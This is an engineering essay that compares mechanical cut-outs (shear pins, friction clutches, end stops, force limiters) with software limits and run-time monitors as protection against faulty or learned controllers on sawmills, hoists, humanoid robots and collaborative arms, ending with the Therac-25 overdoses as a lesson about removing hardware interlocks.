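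According to LEEA's *Overload Protection*, some hand winches have shear pins in the operating handle that break if someone cranks harder than the rated load should require. The operator then can't turn the winch. If the winch is self-sustaining, the load stays where it is, because the pin is between the operator and the mechanism that holds the load. This is the right place for a pin in a hoist, although it only protects against overloads that come through the handle.

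Other overload devices limit the force without releasing the load. LEEA notes that an overloaded air motor stalls, and in some circumstances turns slowly and lowers the load under control. For hoists rated at one tonne or more, LEEA's *Overload Protection Devices* calls for equipment that warns the operator and prevents dangerous movement of the load.

Friction clutches are common in hoists too, and their settings are not especially precise. The manual from R&M Materials Handling (2020) describes one that allows a lift at 110% of the rated load and prevents one above 160%. That band is about as wide, in proportion, as the ±20% usually quoted for plain shear pins. Harrington Hoists' *Testing Friction Clutches* (2015) says the company sets its clutches well above the rated load, to protect against gross overloads and against winding the hook into the hoist. It advises owners not to test them,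 because each slip wears away friction material and lowers the setting, until the hoist can't lift its rated load. John Deere, by contrast, advised tiller owners to slip the clutch regularly so that it doesn't seize. A clutch that slips too easily makes a tiller dig badly, but in a hoist it could let the load down if it sat between the brake and the load.

### Walking robots

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power makes it fall, even though doing so makes most machines safer.

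If the robot fell like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, starting from a lean of 5 degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at 16 miles an hour. At 70 kg, it would fall with nearly 600 joules of energy. These figures are rough, because a robot with limp knees would crumple. The energy is only about 2% of the blade's, but the robot could land on a person, adding to any force from a limb that was already moving.

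Suppose a designer put a shear pin in the robot's knee to protect against a badly trained controller. If the pin broke, the other joints would still have power, and the robot's balance would depend on whether the controller could cope with a leg that no longer responded. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety included fault-tolerant control, meaning software that copes with hardware failures and falls. But here the same controller whose bad behavior broke the pin would have to keep the robot from falling.

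One alternative is to move the robot into a stable posture before removing power. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but kneeling takes working motors, sensors and code, which a passive cut-out is supposed to do without. A tether to an overhead rail would be passive, but it would confine the robot to the rail's path. A wide wheeled base avoids the problem because the robot stays upright without power.

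The international safety standard for these machines was still unfinished in late 2026. ISO's draft, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the older standards weren't enough because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots and the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around.

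The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. By June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun its consultation. A parallel project to adopt it as a European standard started on 9 January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timetable that began in July 2025. If the group keeps to it, the standard will be ready around the middle of 2028.

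Humanoid robots may leave their safety cages before then. Koetsier (2026) wrote in October, in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, that they would do so within 18 months, or by about April 2028, and that the rules were "nowhere near ready".

The standard also won't cover a humanoid folding towels in someone's home, because it applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. A separate standard for legged robots came out in September 2026, but it tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin, 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*). China has begun work on mandatory rules. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for several national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety (周 and 张, Xinhua, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*).

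## Which harms a force limit can bound

A shear pin responds only to the torque passing through its joint, so it can limit the harm from a bad controller only when the harmful action puts enough torque through that joint to break the pin.

In the example mill, the two bolts break at about 1,210 newton-metres. The blade's rim is 66 cm from the shaft's axis, so it takes about 1,830 newtons of drag on the teeth to break the bolts. Sawing at the tractor's full power produces about 800 newtons. A hand would probably add less than 100 newtons, so even during a full-power cut the total would be less than half of what breaks the bolts.

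The bolts may carry less than that, because the blade's momentum supplies part of any brief load. If the hand were in the teeth for a twentieth of a second, the blade would lose less than half a percent of its speed, even without power from the engine.

A learned controller that runs both the carriage and the throttle can do harm in several ways, few of which involve high torque.

| What the controller does | Torque at the bolts | Do they break? |
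|---|---|---|
| Feeds a log so fast that the saw hangs | Passes 1,210 newton-metres if the engine keeps turning | Yes |
| Saws into one of the steel dogs that hold the log | A spike of unknown size | Perhaps, after the teeth have broken |
| Feeds every log slightly too fast | About 530 newton-metres, all day | No, until fatigue breaks them |
| Starts the carriage while someone is clearing away a slab | None from the carriage's movement | No |
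| Keeps sawing with a hand in the blade's path | Up to 66 newton-metres more | No |
| Runs an idle blade at twice its proper speed | Only air and bearing friction | No |
| Cuts every board 3 mm too thin | Normal | No |

A shear pin is most clearly useful in a jam, which mainly threatens the machine. The cases most likely to injure someone involve normal torque or almost none, so the pin doesn't break. An overspeeding blade is one of these cases, though it is easily mistaken for an overload. It stores four times its usual energy, but it takes little torque to keep it at that speed.

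### Devices for other quantities

Engineers have passive devices for several other quantities, and some are older than electrical control.

| Quantity | Device | How it works | After a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | End stop | The moving part runs into a solid block | Back the part away |
| Speed | Centrifugal governor | Spinning weights swing outward and close a throttle or release a brake | A throttle reopens by itself; a latched brake needs a person |
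| Pressure | Relief valve | Fluid pushes a valve open against a spring | Closes when the pressure drops |
| Pressure | Bursting disc | A thin sheet tears and vents the fluid | Fit a new disc |
| Current | Fuse | A wire melts | Fit a new fuse |

A mill could use most of these. The bumpers that OSHA requires at the ends of the carriage track are end stops. A governor on the engine would slow the overspeeding blade if the controller couldn't override it. If the mill turned its logs with a hydraulic cylinder, a relief valve would cap the cylinder's push at the valve's set pressure multiplied by the piston's area. For a 50 mm piston and a valve set to 100 bar, the cap is nearly 20 kilonewtons (kN). That would protect the cylinder and the frame, but a much smaller force would crush a person caught against the log.

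An end stop and a torque limiter can also work together, because the stop turns a position error into a torque. *A Hybrid Hinge-Beam Continuum Robot with Passive Safety Capping* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible, snake-like arm that a motor bends by pulling cables. Small blocks along the arm meet when a section has bent 45 degrees, which prevents further bending that would wear out the arm's plastic beams. When the blocks touched, the cable stopped moving and the motor's torque rose sharply. Over ten trials, contact registered at 1.4 newton-metres, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Chen and colleagues detected the contact from the motor's torque reading, but a torque limiter set slightly higher could respond to the same rise without a sensor.

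No device in the table responds to a person in the way, a movement at the wrong moment or a board of the wrong thickness. Those harms depend on the machine's surroundings or what its owner wanted, and detecting them takes some kind of sensing.

### How hard a robot arm hits

A force limit suits a robot arm that works beside people better than it suits a saw. The arm's surfaces are usually blunt and it moves slowly, so much of the danger comes from the force of contact.

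The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that gives a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. Many of the values come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. These values limit pain, which normally begins well before injury.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, an annex to part 2 of the new standard adopts the contact limits unchanged. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, also says that part 2 includes force and pressure limits, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, traces the new requirements for collaborative robots to the older specification. ISO (2025) still describes that specification as a complement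 to the standard.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot that takes part in the impact, m_R. The other is the part of the body that it hits, m_H. The spring is the flesh, with stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v and squeezes the flesh until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is the moment of greatest force. By then the spring has taken up an energy of

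½ × μ × v², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

The quantity μ (mu), called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(μ × k)

Doubling the speed doubles the force, whereas doubling the robot's mass raises it by at most 41%.

Zanella and colleagues work through the limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. The specification's rule takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the payload, which comes to 5.545 kg for a Panda with no tool. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the body. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The reduced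 mass is then 0.54 kg, and at 1 metre a second the peak force is

F = 1 × √(0.54 × 75,000) ≈ 200 newtons

The limit for a hand is 140 newtons in sustained contact and 280 newtons in an impact lasting under half a second. The specification doubles the limit for brief contact on every part of the body except the face, skull and forehead. A hand that isn't pinned against anything could therefore take this blow.

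A hand against a wall can't move away, so it behaves as though its mass were infinite, and the reduced mass μ rises to the robot's full 5.545 kg. The same arm at the same speed now produces about 645 newtons, which exceeds the sustained limit of 140 newtons that applies in this case. The table gives the same calculation for other parts of the body.

| Part of the body | Peak force at 1 m/s, free to recoil | Limit for a brief contact | Highest speed, free to recoil | Highest speed, trapped |
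|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or finger | 200 N | 280 N | 1.4 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Forearm | 240 N | 320 N | 1.3 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Chest | 350 N | 280 N | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Face | 430 N | 65 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

If a robot can't tell which part of a person it might hit, or whether there is a wall behind them, it has to assume a trapped face and move at 0.10 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot that could recognise a free arm or torso, and allow for its own posture, could move more than ten times faster within the same limits. A passive limit can't vary with the body part, so it always has to be set for a trapped face.

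Researchers disagree about how cautious the ISO/TS 15066 limits are. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit "severely conservative". They object that the specification's rule for the robot's mass often overestimates it, and that every collision is treated as fully inelastic, with no rebound. The first objection is sound for most postures, although the rule can also underestimate the mass. On the second, Zanella and colleagues point out that the force peaks before any rebound starts, so the limit doesn't depend on it. They think the specification is too lenient for a trapped person, because it lowers the permitted force but keeps the body's mass in the formula as though the person could still recoil.

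The robot's weight also matters more when the head is trapped. Lauzier's 2011 Université Laval thesis, *Mécanismes de sécurité pour l’interaction physique humain-robot*, summarises crash tests that Sami Haddadin and colleagues published in 2008 and 2009, which used several robots to check a model much like the one above. A moderately heavy robot was about as dangerous as a very heavy one when the head was free to move, but the robot's mass became critical when the head was trapped. Of the robots studied, only the LWR III, a very light arm, was safe for a trapped head at 1 or 2 metres a second, and even it was unsafe for the upper jaw at 2 metres a second.

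The formula shows why. Raising the robot's effective mass from 50 to 500 kg increases the peak force on a free 4.4 kg head by only 4%, because the robot knocks the head away. If the head is against a wall, the same change multiplies the peak force by 3.2.

A force limit also doesn't account for the shape of whatever makes contact. Fifty newtons from a padded forearm is a nudge, but the same force from the point of a knife will go through skin. The specification therefore has separate pressure limits, which IBF Solutions says matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. A clutch in the robot's wrist would slip at the same force whether the tool was blunt or sharp.

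### Clutches in robot joints

The peak force of a collision, F = v√(μk), depends on relative speed v, reduced mass μ and contact stiffness k, not on motor torque. The arm is already moving when a torque limiter responds, so its speed and mass largely determine the impact force. A limiter can still help by capping the force the motor applies after impact and by removing the motor's contribution to the robot's effective mass.

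The motor can account for a large share of a robot arm's inertia. A gearbox that slows a motor by a factor of 100 multiplies the motor's apparent inertia by 10,000, so a small rotor can be as hard to stop as the arm it moves. Lauzier's figures come from one joint of the PUMA 560, a well-known industrial arm. At the joint, the motor has an effective inertia of 0.83 kg·m², and the link, the rigid section of arm beyond the joint, has 0.644 kg·m². At the end of the 43 cm link, the motor and link together act like a mass of 7.9 kg, compared with 3.4 kg for the link alone.

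By the simple formula, a clutch that disconnected the motor perfectly would cut the peak force on a trapped head by about a third. On a free head of 4.8 kg, the mass Lauzier used, it would cut the peak force by less than a fifth. The remaining force comes from the link, which is on the load side of the clutch and keeps moving, as the saw blade does after its bolts break.

In Lauzier's more detailed simulations, clutches also protected a trapped head much more than a free one at 2 metres a second. With a rigid joint and a trapped head, the peak force rose from about 2,460 to 5,550 newtons when he raised the motor's inertia to ten times the link's. With a clutch in the joint, the motor's inertia made almost no difference. He had set the clutch to slip at the motor's maximum torque, so the robot kept its full strength in normal work.

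To address the link's inertia, Lauzier simulated covering the arm with a centimetre of silicone. This padding protected a free head better than the clutch did, but against a trapped head the padding was almost fully compressed once the force reached about 1,000 newtons. The clutch and the padding reduce different parts of the impact, and using both worked best in the simulations.

Lauzier then built four adjustable clutches and fitted one to each joint of a real arm. In each clutch, a small actuator squeezes a stack of aluminium discs, and the squeezing force sets the torque at which they slip. When a light sensor detects the slip, the controller cuts the current to the motors.

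In Lauzier's slow test, at 6.5 cm a second, the arm should have slipped at 21.6 newtons and did so slightly above that. In the fast test, at 1.17 metres a second, he set the limit to about 18 newtons and turned off the automatic stop. The force shot up to about 130 newtons, seven times the limit, before falling back to it. Lauzier attributes the peak to the inertia of the link. The arm hit a rigid obstacle, and flesh would have softened the blow, but 130 newtons is still twice the limit for contact with a face.

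The clutches were also inaccurate. Lauzier pushed on the arm from 23 directions and calculated the torque at which each joint had slipped. All four slipped above their settings, by an average of 2.1 newton-metres, or more than a quarter. The worst slipped at 9.6 newton-metres instead of 6.3. He suspected friction from sideways loads and concluded that the design wasn't yet accurate enough for its purpose. The errors were somewhat larger than the ±20% usually quoted for plain shear pins, and they were dangerous because they let the arm push harder than intended.

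Even a perfect clutch limits only torque, and the force a person feels also depends on where the arm touches them. If a joint slips at 20 newton-metres, the arm can push with 40 newtons at half a metre from the joint and with 200 newtons at 10 cm. The force can also become very large when the arm is nearly straight, just as a nearly straight knee can hold up a heavy load with little muscular effort. Haddadin and colleagues found this in their trapped collisions too, even when the arm had little speed or inertia.

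Lauzier and his supervisor, Clément Gosselin, dealt with this by having the controller change the settings as the arm moved. *Series Clutch Actuators for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes an adjustable clutch in series with each motor. The clutches' limits vary with the robot's posture to keep the static force at the tool to a chosen level. When a clutch slips, it triggers an emergency stop and disconnects the inertia on the motor's side.

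This solves the geometry problem but gives up the shear pin's independence from software, which is what makes it interesting. The slip is still mechanical, but a program now sets the torque at which it happens, using the arm's position. A fault in that program could raise the limit just when the arm was pushing hardest.

A limiter with a fixed setting avoids that problem. Université Laval's *Force Limiting Devices* describes the aim as an arm that stays stiff until an outside force passes a threshold, then lets the struck link disengage. Meiying Zhang's thesis, from the same laboratory, proposes an arm with several passive limiters set to constant thresholds. It cites older limits of 150 newtons of static force and 80 watts of power for work beside people. At 150 newtons, the 80-watt limit allows a speed of about 0.53 metres a second.

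For robots that hang from overhead rails, Lauzier proposes a force limiter between the robot's heavy base and its tool. In the simplest version, the tool hangs from a hinged parallelogram with a torque limiter at one of the hinges. The parallelogram makes the limiter trip at the same sideways force wherever the tool is pushed. If the tool hits someone, it swings away while a brake stops the base. Because the limiter is close to the tool, there is little mass on the tool side, and the robot's posture doesn't affect the limit.

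Lauzier built a version that gives way in two directions and set it to 40 newtons in each. In slow collisions it released at about that force, plus friction in the hinges. Diagonal pushes took more force than he had calculated, probably also because of friction. The peak force stayed level up to a certain impact speed, then rose roughly in proportion to speed. A well-placed limiter can thus keep the force near its rating in slow collisions, but in fast ones the mass beyond the limiter largely determines the peak force.

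The limit also restricts the robot's useful work. In Lauzier's example, a hanging robot fits wheels to a Chevrolet Corvette, and the tool and wheel together weigh 15 kg. If the limiter gives way in three directions and the maximum force is 150 newtons, it releases at 86.6 newtons in its weakest direction. The robot can then accelerate at no more than 5.8 metres per second squared without tripping the limiter, which is ample for the job. A spring or counterweight has to carry the wheel's weight, which would otherwise use up most of the allowed force.

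A shear pin weak enough to protect a person trapped against a post would break every time the sawmill carriage started. Bringing a 4,000-pound carriage to 200 feet a minute in one second takes about 1,840 newtons, and ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons on a trapped chest.

### A saw that detects skin

SawStop makes a table saw that protects the hand itself. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade, and because skin conducts, a touch changes the signal. The electronics then burn through a thin wire holding back a spring, which drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The company advertises a stop within 5 milliseconds, which typically leaves a small cut where there might have been an amputation. The owner then has to replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade.

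Like a shear pin, the SawStop brake works within milliseconds, sacrifices a part, has a fixed threshold and does not learn. It protects people because it detects contact with skin, which requires a sensor, a processor and electrical power. The protection is therefore lost if the power fails while the blade is coasting, or if someone switches the system off to cut conductive material.

Sawmills cut fresh logs, which can be wet enough to conduct electricity and set off the brake. The mill's larger blade is also harder to stop, because it stores 26 kilojoules, compared with roughly 0.6 for a 10-inch table-saw blade at 4,000 revolutions a minute. To stop the mill's blade in 5 milliseconds, a brake would have to apply about 280 kN at the rim, eleven times the average force in the quarter-turn jam. Guards and barriers are a better way to keep hands out of a blade that size.

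### Coverage

How much a cut-out is worth depends on its *coverage*, the share of harmful controller behaviour that would push the load past the cut-out's threshold. A short formula combines it with the software limit:

Harm per year = W × p × [(1 − c) + c × m]

The controller commands something dangerous W times a year, and p is the chance that the software limit fails to stop it. That chance may be substantial if the limit and the controller rely on the same faulty sensor. Of the dangerous commands that get past the software, a share c, called the coverage, reaches the cut-out's threshold, and the cut-out misses a fraction m of these. The remaining share, 1 − c, never reaches the threshold, so the cut-out does not stop it.

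The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from a real machine. They include one dangerous command a year and a software limit that fails one time in ten.

| Coverage (c) | Missed trips (m) | Harmful events per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-out | – | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.070 | 14 years |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.070 | 14 years |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 170 years |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 19 years |

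The quality of the pin hardly matters at low coverage, because most of the harm occurs without the force coming near the threshold. A pin that never missed an overload would leave the owner barely better off than one that missed 1% of them. At high coverage, quality matters a great deal, and a box of bolts that were too strong could undo most of the benefit.

The formula counts every harmful event equally, so a bent arbor weighs as much as a lost hand. An owner would do better to apply it separately to the machine and to people. Overload causes most damage to the mill's driveline, so coverage of 0.95 might be reasonable there. For injuries, coverage might be 0.02, and the bolts would then reduce them from 0.1 a year to 0.098.

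The formula also assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that the software is as likely to miss an overload as any other danger, and that the pin is no more likely to fail when the software does. A careless owner could break the second assumption by disabling the software and replacing the pin with a harder bolt.

The first assumption is weaker still, because overloads are the easiest dangerous commands for software to catch. Suppose half of the dangerous commands are overloads, and the software misses only 1% of those but 19% of the rest. It still misses 10% on average, and with c = 0.5 and m = 0.01 the formula predicts about 0.05 harmful events a year. The true figure is 0.095, because the pin can't catch nearly any of the commands that the software misses. For coverage, the formula should use the share of overloads among those missed commands, which is only 5% here.

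## Software limits compared with a mechanical cut-out

A computer-controlled motor usually has several software limits before anyone considers adding a shear pin. To compare these limits with a pin on one machine, suppose the mill's owner replaces the tractor with a 40-horsepower electric motor, gives the carriage its own motor and lets a trained network set both speeds. An electronic drive powers each motor, turning speed commands into current in the motor's windings.

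### Between the command and the motor

The simplest software limit caps the commanded speed. If the maximum is 200 feet a minute, a request for 300 reaches the carriage drive as 200. This takes one cycle of the program, often a few milliseconds. But the code checks only the command, not the carriage's actual speed. If a faulty sensor reports half the true speed, the drive will push the carriage to 400 feet a minute to meet a command of 200.

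A current limit, which works inside the drive, is the software limit most like a shear pin. Torque in an electric motor is roughly proportional to current, so capping the current also caps the torque. The drive measures current thousands of times a second with its own sensors, and the cap still holds if the computer sending the commands crashes.

A watchdog timer stops the machine unless the control program keeps resetting it, so it catches a program that has frozen. A badly trained network could feed every log too fast without triggering the timer, because the program would still be resetting it.

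A separate program can monitor what the machine is doing. In Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs the machine and a simple one stands by. The monitoring program switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine to safety. Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance. It is attractive for learned controllers because engineers need to understand only the simple controller and the switching rule, not the neural network.

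On the mill, the simple controller could do nothing but brake the carriage. The carriage may keep its speed, v, only as long as

v × T + v² / 2a ≤ d

where T is the time between checks, a is the braking deceleration and d is the clear distance ahead. At 200 feet a minute (1.02 metres a second), with ten checks a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the carriage needs 62 cm. If a person could step onto the track only 40 cm ahead, the checker would have to hold the carriage to 0.8 metres a second whenever someone might be nearby.

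Many modern drives have a built-in function called safe torque off. When an emergency button or a safety controller removes a signal, circuits in the drive block the pulses that switch its power transistors, and the motor can no longer produce torque. Much as when a shear pin breaks, the motor can then no longer hold the load, so a hoist still needs its brake.

The delays in this table are typical values, and products vary.

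| Layer | What it reads | Delay | What it depends on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped command | The command | 1 to 10 milliseconds | The control program and its processor | Anyone who can edit the program |
| Current limit | Current in the motor | Under a millisecond | The drive's sensors and built-in code | Anyone with access to the drive's settings |
| Watchdog timer | A regular signal from the program | Milliseconds to seconds, as set | The timer and the switch it operates | The programmer or the electrician |
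| Separate checker | Position, speed, and sometimes people or obstacles | One check, plus the time to slow down | Its sensors, its processor and a correct model of the machine | Whoever maintains the safety program |
| Safe torque off | A signal from a button, switch or safety controller | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | The wiring and the drive's safety circuit | Someone with access to the electrical cabinet |
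| Shear pin | Torque through the joint | A few milliseconds | The metal, and someone having fitted the right bolt | Anyone with a spanner |

Someone can rewrite a software limit, sometimes from far away, whereas changing a bolt takes a person at the machine.

### A motor strapped to a leg

Van der Kooij, Fricke and colleagues (2021) built a device that has several of these layers and pushes on a person's leg. *Identification of Hip and Knee Joint Impedance During the Swing Phase* describes a motor fixed to a treadmill's frame and joined to the walker's left thigh by two carbon-fibre rods. While the leg swung forward, the motor gave it a 40-newton push for a tenth of a second. The researchers used the leg's response to estimate how stiff the hip and knee were in nine volunteers.

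A PC runs the control program 1,000 times a second and sends speed commands over a network to the motor's drive. The program is hand-written, not learned. An ordinary version of it had become unstable in contact with people, so the limits guarded against a fault that had already occurred.

| Quantity | A limiter restrains the motor at | A sensor check switches it off at | The drive switches it off at |
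|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from neutral | 1.22 radians (70°) | 1.31 radians (75°) | 1.34 radians (77°) |
| Speed | 4.71 radians a second | 6.28 radians a second | – |
| Acceleration | 500 radians per second squared | – | – |
| Torque | – | 120 newton-metres | – |

(The paper gives the speed cut-out in metres a second, evidently a slip for radians.)

The first and mildest response comes from the limiter, which slows the motor's arm at a steady rate as it nears 70 degrees. Past that angle, the limiter blocks movement farther out but still allows movement back. The sensor check has slightly wider bounds because van der Kooij and colleagues didn't want the motor to shut off at every small overshoot. If that check failed with the arm at the limiter's top speed, the arm would reach the drive's own cut-out about 6 milliseconds later.

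The torque cut-out is much looser. It trips at 120 newton-metres, when the 45 cm rod on the motor shaft pushes with about 270 newtons, nearly seven times the force of the experiment's pushes. Like the mill's bolts, which break at 2.3 times full load, it guards against large faults without interrupting normal work.

The walker and the experimenter each have an emergency button within reach, and a harness catches the walker in a fall. The buttons would be too slow for a sudden fault, because at top speed the arm would turn 135 degrees in half a second, well past every limit in the table.

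The listed safety features include no mechanical cut-out in the drive. A slip clutch on the motor shaft could cap the torque without relying on the PC, but it would not stop an arm that swung too far with little force. Padded end stops would handle that fault better.

### What software does better

A mill with only a shear pin can respond to an overload in one way, and only after the saw has jammed. Software could slow the feed when the saw had dropped 30 revolutions a minute below idling speed, before the drop reached Lunstrum's limit of 50. The saw would keep turning and the sawyer would finish the board. The same program could set different feed limits for pine and oak, and hold the carriage still while anyone was on the track.

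Slowing down is even more valuable for loads that can't safely lose their drive, such as a hoisted log or a walking robot. After a false alarm, the operator restarts the machine without replacing any parts, whereas D had to fit new bolts.

Software can also record the speed, the log being processed and the last command before a stop. A broken bolt shows only that the torque was too high or that fatigue had weakened the bolt.

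*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot-arm controller whose limits depend on both position and speed. "Passive" here refers to how the controller handles energy; it still needs sensors, a processor and power. The controller checks whether the arm could brake in time to avoid hitting itself, an obstacle or the end of a joint's travel. Near the edge of the safe range, it changes the motor torques just enough to keep the arm inside. In one test, a person gave a Franka arm only rough target positions, and the arm pressed the button on a desk lamp while staying clear of the rest of the lamp.

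A force limit could not prevent collisions this way, since the arm has to slow down before it touches anything. But the program's predictions can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on 3 million simulated examples to predict whether the arm will hit itself. It classified 99.27% of all test cases and 99.74% of the safe ones correctly. If half the test cases were unsafe, it classified about 1.2% of those as safe. The rule for outside obstacles is also soft, so the program may break it, at a penalty, when it can't satisfy every limit at once.

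The load at which a shear pin breaks also has an error of ±20%, but that error comes from the metal, so an unfamiliar movement doesn't increase it.

### The motor's own momentum

Software can do little about a hard jam, because the spinning motor stores energy that the drive can't remove in time.

Suppose the mill's new motor runs at 1,760 revolutions a minute and belts or gears reduce this to 540 at the blade, a ratio of 3.26. A rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m², a plausible figure for this size of motor, then acts at the blade's shaft like

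0.25 × 3.26² ≈ 2.7 kg·m²

If the blade stops in a quarter of a turn, as in the earlier example, the shaft has to slow the rotor at about 1,000 radians per second squared. This takes a torque of about 2,700 newton-metres, more than twice what breaks the two bolts. A current limit doesn't help, because the torque comes from the rotor's momentum.

A shear pin can protect the arbor from a hung saw in a way that faster software could not. Even if the drive detected the jam instantly and braked the motor at one and a half times full-load torque, it would supply only 790 of the 2,700 newton-metres, and the shaft would have to carry the other 1,900. Bolts serving as shear pins between the speed reduction and the blade would break at about 1,210 newton-metres and disconnect the rotor.

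### Failures that disable several layers

Two limits that each fail one time in a hundred would fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. They seldom are. Safety engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", β, the share of failures whose cause disables both limits at once:

chance that both fail ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

Here p is the chance that each limit fails by itself. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both limits fail about one time in 930, which is about eleven times as often as if they failed independently. A third limit with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. If the owner instead adds a pin that misses one overload in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both limits and the pin all fail about one time in 93,000. The pin helps only with overloads, which may account for a small share of the harm.

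In the leg device, several safeguards can fail together if they share a sensor or a computer. The PC and the drive may both take the arm's angle from one encoder, a sensor on the motor shaft. If that encoder slips by 20 degrees, all three angle limits will be wrong by 20 degrees. A second encoder on the arm would expose the error. If the limiter and the sensor check run on the same PC as the controller, one crash can stop all of them, leaving only the drive's cut-out and the buttons.

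When network messages stop arriving, a drive may keep running the motor at the last commanded speed unless a watchdog stops it. A complete loss of power at least removes the motor's torque. A brief dip in power can be worse if it restarts the computer that checks the limits while the motor keeps running.

Software faults don't affect a shear pin, but a design mistake can affect both the pin and the software limit. If an engineer overestimates the strength of the mill's arbor, the software limit will be too high and the pin will be too strong.

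### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

The machine could treat shallow tissue with a beam of electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired the electron beam at a metal target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter then evened out the rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The high-current beam was dangerous if the target and filter weren't in its path.

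AECL and the French company CGR had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their original safety hardware. The Therac-20 had circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer, as well as mechanical interlocks, which block operation when a part is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware. It also reused code from both earlier models.

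In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced the programming errors and excluded any that remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. She corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but a coding error made the program check for changes only during the first part of that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to match the corrected entry, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

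The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain, and a dose of 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

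Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. A whole-body dose of about 500 rads kills half of those exposed. He died five months after the overdose. The dose reading was the only measurement that could have warned the operator, but it was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them how fast the data had to be entered.

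When news of the Tyler accidents spread, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same error. The centre taught students on the machine, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, before the problem stopped for months. Borger found that this happened when someone edited the treatment data in certain ways, which beginners tended to do by accident. The same bug was the cause, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

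Leveson and Turner call the bug "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, and it evidently seemed that way in Chicago. But the hardware was stopping a dangerous command each time, so these were not nuisance trips in the sense used for the sawmill. Because no patient was hurt, nobody had a reason to look for the fault. The circuits protected the Therac-20's patients but also made its software look safer than it was. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 shared routines with the Therac-20 until the bug turned up in both.

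If a learned controller breaks a shear pin every few weeks and the mill owner just replaces the pin, the owner may miss a fault in the controller. That fault will matter when someone installs the same controller on a mill without a shear pin. Recording the controller's commands before each break would help the owner tell whether a bad command or a fatigued pin caused it.

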